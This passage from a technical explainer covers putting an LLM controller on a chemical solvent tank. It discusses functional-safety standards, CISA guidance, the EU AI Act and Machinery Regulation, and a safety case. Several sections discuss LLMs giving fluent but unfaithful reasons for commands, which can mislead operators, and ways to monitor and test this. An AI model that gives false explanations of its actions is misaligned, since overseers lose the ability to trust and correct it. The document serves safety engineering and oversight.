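Simulator tests are weaker support for the first row than they appear. An LLM that missed more than one upset in ten would have less than a 5% chance of passing 29 independent tests without a miss, and a simulator could run those tests in an afternoon. But engineers choose the simulated upsets, and a real one may involve a sensor fault they didn't think of. A model that misreads one such upset will probably misread similar ones, so the tests are not independent in the way the statistics require. The LLM also can't protect the tank against an upset it caused itself.

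IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction credited to an ordinary control system to a factor of ten, even with good evidence. The same limit applies to the safety layers described earlier, however simple their rules are, unless engineers build them to the standard. If the LLM's failure behaviour is unknown, no credit for it is defensible, which is the case in the second row.

The third row also needs evidence. The 35 days of shadow running in the previous section were compatible with up to about 31 dangerous commands a year. Ruling out more than one a year with the same confidence takes three years without a dangerous command. Showing that the model matches the conventional controller's figure of one in ten years takes 30 years without one. Each new version of the model would restart the count.

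If the true figure were 31 dangerous commands a year, and each would overflow the tank if nothing intervened, the shutdown function would have to act about every 12 days. Engineers would therefore use the scale for frequent demands. If the function failed, the next dangerous command would soon cause a spill, so the accident frequency would be roughly the function's failure rate multiplied by the wall's 0.1. To meet the owner's target, the function could fail dangerously only 0.0002 times a year, or $2.3 \times 10^{-8}$ times an hour, which is again SIL 3.

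That calculation no longer includes the LLM's failure rate, because the shutdown function and the wall must provide all the required risk reduction. SIL 3 functions often need duplicate sensors, duplicate valves and frequent tests. The owner should compare that cost with what the LLM saves, or consider a simpler change such as an overflow pipe into an empty tank.

### International standards for AI in safety functions

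*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The tank with an LLM controller and a conventional shutdown function is an example of the second case.

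TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II doesn't fit those standards fully, but additional methods can fill the gaps. For Class III, nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods. A general-purpose LLM that chooses commands probably belongs in Class III today, since its developers can't specify its behaviour in advance or trace a command to a reviewed rule.

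The report's treatment of AI also depends on how it is used, and is strictest for AI that makes decisions within a safety function. An AI system outside the safety function may still affect it indirectly, for instance by making it act more often, as the LLM did in the tank calculation. An LLM that runs on a separate computer and can only read data may have no effect on the safety function.

The next edition of IEC 61508 will bring these classes into the main standard. *Standards Development*, by The 61508 Association, an industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The second edition, from 2010, remains in force until then. Voting on the first part of the new edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. BSI, the British standards body, published the draft scope for comment.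 It covers Class I software, covers Class II only in combination with the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, and does not cover Class III.

The scope of the draft software part, also published by BSI, is less clear. It mentions Classes II and III after Class I without stating whether the standard applies to them in the same way. A plant should not read this as permission to put an LLM in a safety function, particularly since the general part limits even Class II.

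The draft general part also allows hardware to have a SIL whatever class of software it runs. A supplier could therefore accurately advertise a SIL-rated computer running an LLM, although the rating would cover only the computer. A buyer needs to ask which function has the rating.

TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, sets requirements for the subject covered in TR 5469, which engineers are meant to use with existing safety standards. DIN, the German standards body, lists the first part as requirements and the other two as guidance and worked examples. The part containing the examples was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. A plant that wants an LLM inside a safety function currently has no established route to approval, but conventional protection around an LLM fits existing standards.

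### Government guidance on AI in plants

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This joint advice to operators of critical infrastructure is voluntary. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment.

The agencies warn that AI can invent plausible but false information, and conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They say LLMs typically run in business networks, perhaps using data exported from the plant, while smaller predictive models run closer to the equipment.

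This advice does not rule out letting an LLM adjust a comfort setpoint. But the agencies ask operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for doing so. Staff should know how to check the AI's output against other sensors or what they can see and hear.

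CISA and its partners ask for logs to include timestamps, inputs and outputs, and an identity for the AI that is distinct from every user and machine account. A separate identity would remove the ambiguity of shared accounts described earlier. They also recommend that suppliers tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

Their advice on explanations is harder to apply. They list lack of explainability as a risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose and systems harder to audit, and they suggest that operators request clear documentation of the decision-making process with the AI's outputs. Later, they call it an open question whether explainability tools are adequate for operational technology. An operator could follow the first suggestion by having an LLM print a reason with every command, and the guidance would not require anyone to test whether those reasons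 reflected how the LLM chose the command.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on high-risk systems. An industrial controller can be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product or in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates and changed the scope. It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

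| Use of the LLM | Main rules | They apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in a gas, water, heating or electricity supply | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a product such as pressure equipment, if the product needs an outside assessment | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of a machine, if the machine needs an outside assessment | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements still to come | AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
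| Energy saving in an office, where a failure endangers nobody | No high-risk duties | – |

The Omnibus defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimisation do not count as safety components. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety does count, whatever the supplier calls it.

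A bad command from the LLM could start a dangerous event in the solvent tank, but the shutdown function should stop it. It is unclear from the text whether the LLM's failure "endangers" anyone when this independent protection is in place. Even if it does, the LLM is high-risk only if it also falls within one of the listed products or kinds of infrastructure, and many controllers in chemical plants may not.

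Where the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. Suppliers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer where other law requires it. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that describe its accuracy and limits. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it.

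The Omnibus did not amend these three articles. None of them explicitly requires a plant to save the model's exact input or reasoning trace, so a log could meet the legal minimum and still lack the detail needed for a replay.

Another provision may help a company that builds a high-risk controller on someone else's model. It requires the model's supplier to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The company could use this to ask for full reasoning traces instead of summaries, but the text does not mention traces, and the supplier might argue that compliance doesn't depend on them.

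Controllers on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. An owner who installs an LLM controller in 2027 and replaces its model in 2029 may therefore bring it under the rules. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change, though a new model can change every command the controller issues.

### What the Machinery Regulation adds

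The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, a date the Omnibus did not change. The Omnibus did remove machinery from the part of the AI Act that imposes the full high-risk duties. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection without dropping it, but nobody can check that until the Commission adopts the new text.

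The Machinery Regulation has rules for machines that have "self-evolving" behaviour and work with some autonomy. Their control systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the data is kept for a year. It is unclear whether an LLM counts as self-evolving if its weights stay fixed after delivery.

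Where relevant, such a machine must also tell operators what it plans to do and why, in a form they can understand. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a stated reason. An LLM could easily meet it with a fluent sentence, because the rule requires an explanation that operators can understand but includes no test of whether it is faithful.

The AI Act also doesn't define faithfulness or set a threshold for it. Its transparency rules require output that users can interpret and, where applicable, information that helps explain it. A regulator could reasonably argue that a false reason breaks these rules because it prevents operators from interpreting a command correctly. Technical standards written under the Act could define faithfulness and set a threshold.

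The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but this right excludes safety components in critical infrastructure. Someone living beside a gas network could not use it to demand the reasons for an LLM controller's commands. Where the right does apply, it requires an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not a counterfactual test.

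### A safety case for the tank

A safety case brings the evidence together in a form that a regulator or independent engineer can challenge. It starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and gives an argument and evidence for each. For the tank, the main claim could be that an LLM can set the inflow without raising the frequency of a serious accident above once in 50,000 years. An outline might look like this:

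| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A bad command causes a spill only if the shutdown function also fails | The function has its own level sensor and valve | SIL 3 assessment, test records and a check for shared parts |
| The simple controller normally takes over before the shutdown function has to act | Fixed software removes the LLM's authority above 84 cm | Code review and handover tests, including slow valves and a level sensor that reads low |
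| Operators stop some bad proposals | They compare each proposal with independent readings | Trials with planted bad proposals |
| Engineers can find the cause of a bad command | They can replay saved inputs and change one factor at a time | Complete logs and trials with known faults |
| The other claims survive changes to the plant or the LLM | Engineers assess each change before making it | Change records and repeated tests |

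The first claim, together with the wall, supports the accident frequency. The claim does not depend on the LLM's stated reasons, and even excellent reasons could not strengthen it. If the LLM wrote that it had checked the level and found it safe, an assessor would still ask for the shutdown sensor's test records.

Stated reasons matter more to the claim about operators, because they may help operators notice bad proposals or persuade operators to accept them. An instructor could test this by showing operators the same bad proposals with no reason, with a faithful reason, and with a false reason that fits the plant's data. If operators caught fewer bad proposals with the false reasons, the plant would have to improve the screen or remove the reasons.

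The owner should be cautious about claiming a numerical risk reduction from operators' checks, even if the trial goes well. If operators stopped 83% of bad proposals, the share that doctors in the intensive-care study said they would stop, 17% would still get through, which is only about a sixfold reduction.

A stated reason can support the claim about diagnosis if engineers have measured how often such reasons are faithful. Suppose they run counterfactual tests on 200 saved decisions and find that the factor the LLM cited affected the command in 186 of them, or 93% (95% interval roughly 89% to 96%). That seems good enough for choosing what to investigate first. But if the tests confirmed the reasons for 176 of 180 decisions in normal operation and only 10 of 20 during sensor faults, the safety case should allow engineers to use stated reasons as leads in normal operation and tell them to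 ignore the reasons when a sensor may be faulty.

The engineers would also have to test factors that the LLM did not cite, as in the earlier replays. Even a 99% faithfulness rate would not be a safety integrity level, which limits how often a protective function fails to act. The rate would measure how often an explanation was accurate.

The consistency check described earlier, in which software compares the model's stated reason with its command, is useful even if the reasons are unfaithful. To justify using it, engineers would insert known contradictions into saved outputs, count how many the software caught, and count its false alarms on ordinary decisions. The safety case could not treat a passed check as evidence that a command was safe, because a model that misread the level would probably write a reason that matched its mistake.

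If the plant later replaces the LLM, the results of the operator trials and counterfactual tests no longer apply. The assessment of the shutdown function can remain valid, as long as the new controller still can't reach that function's sensor, logic or valve.
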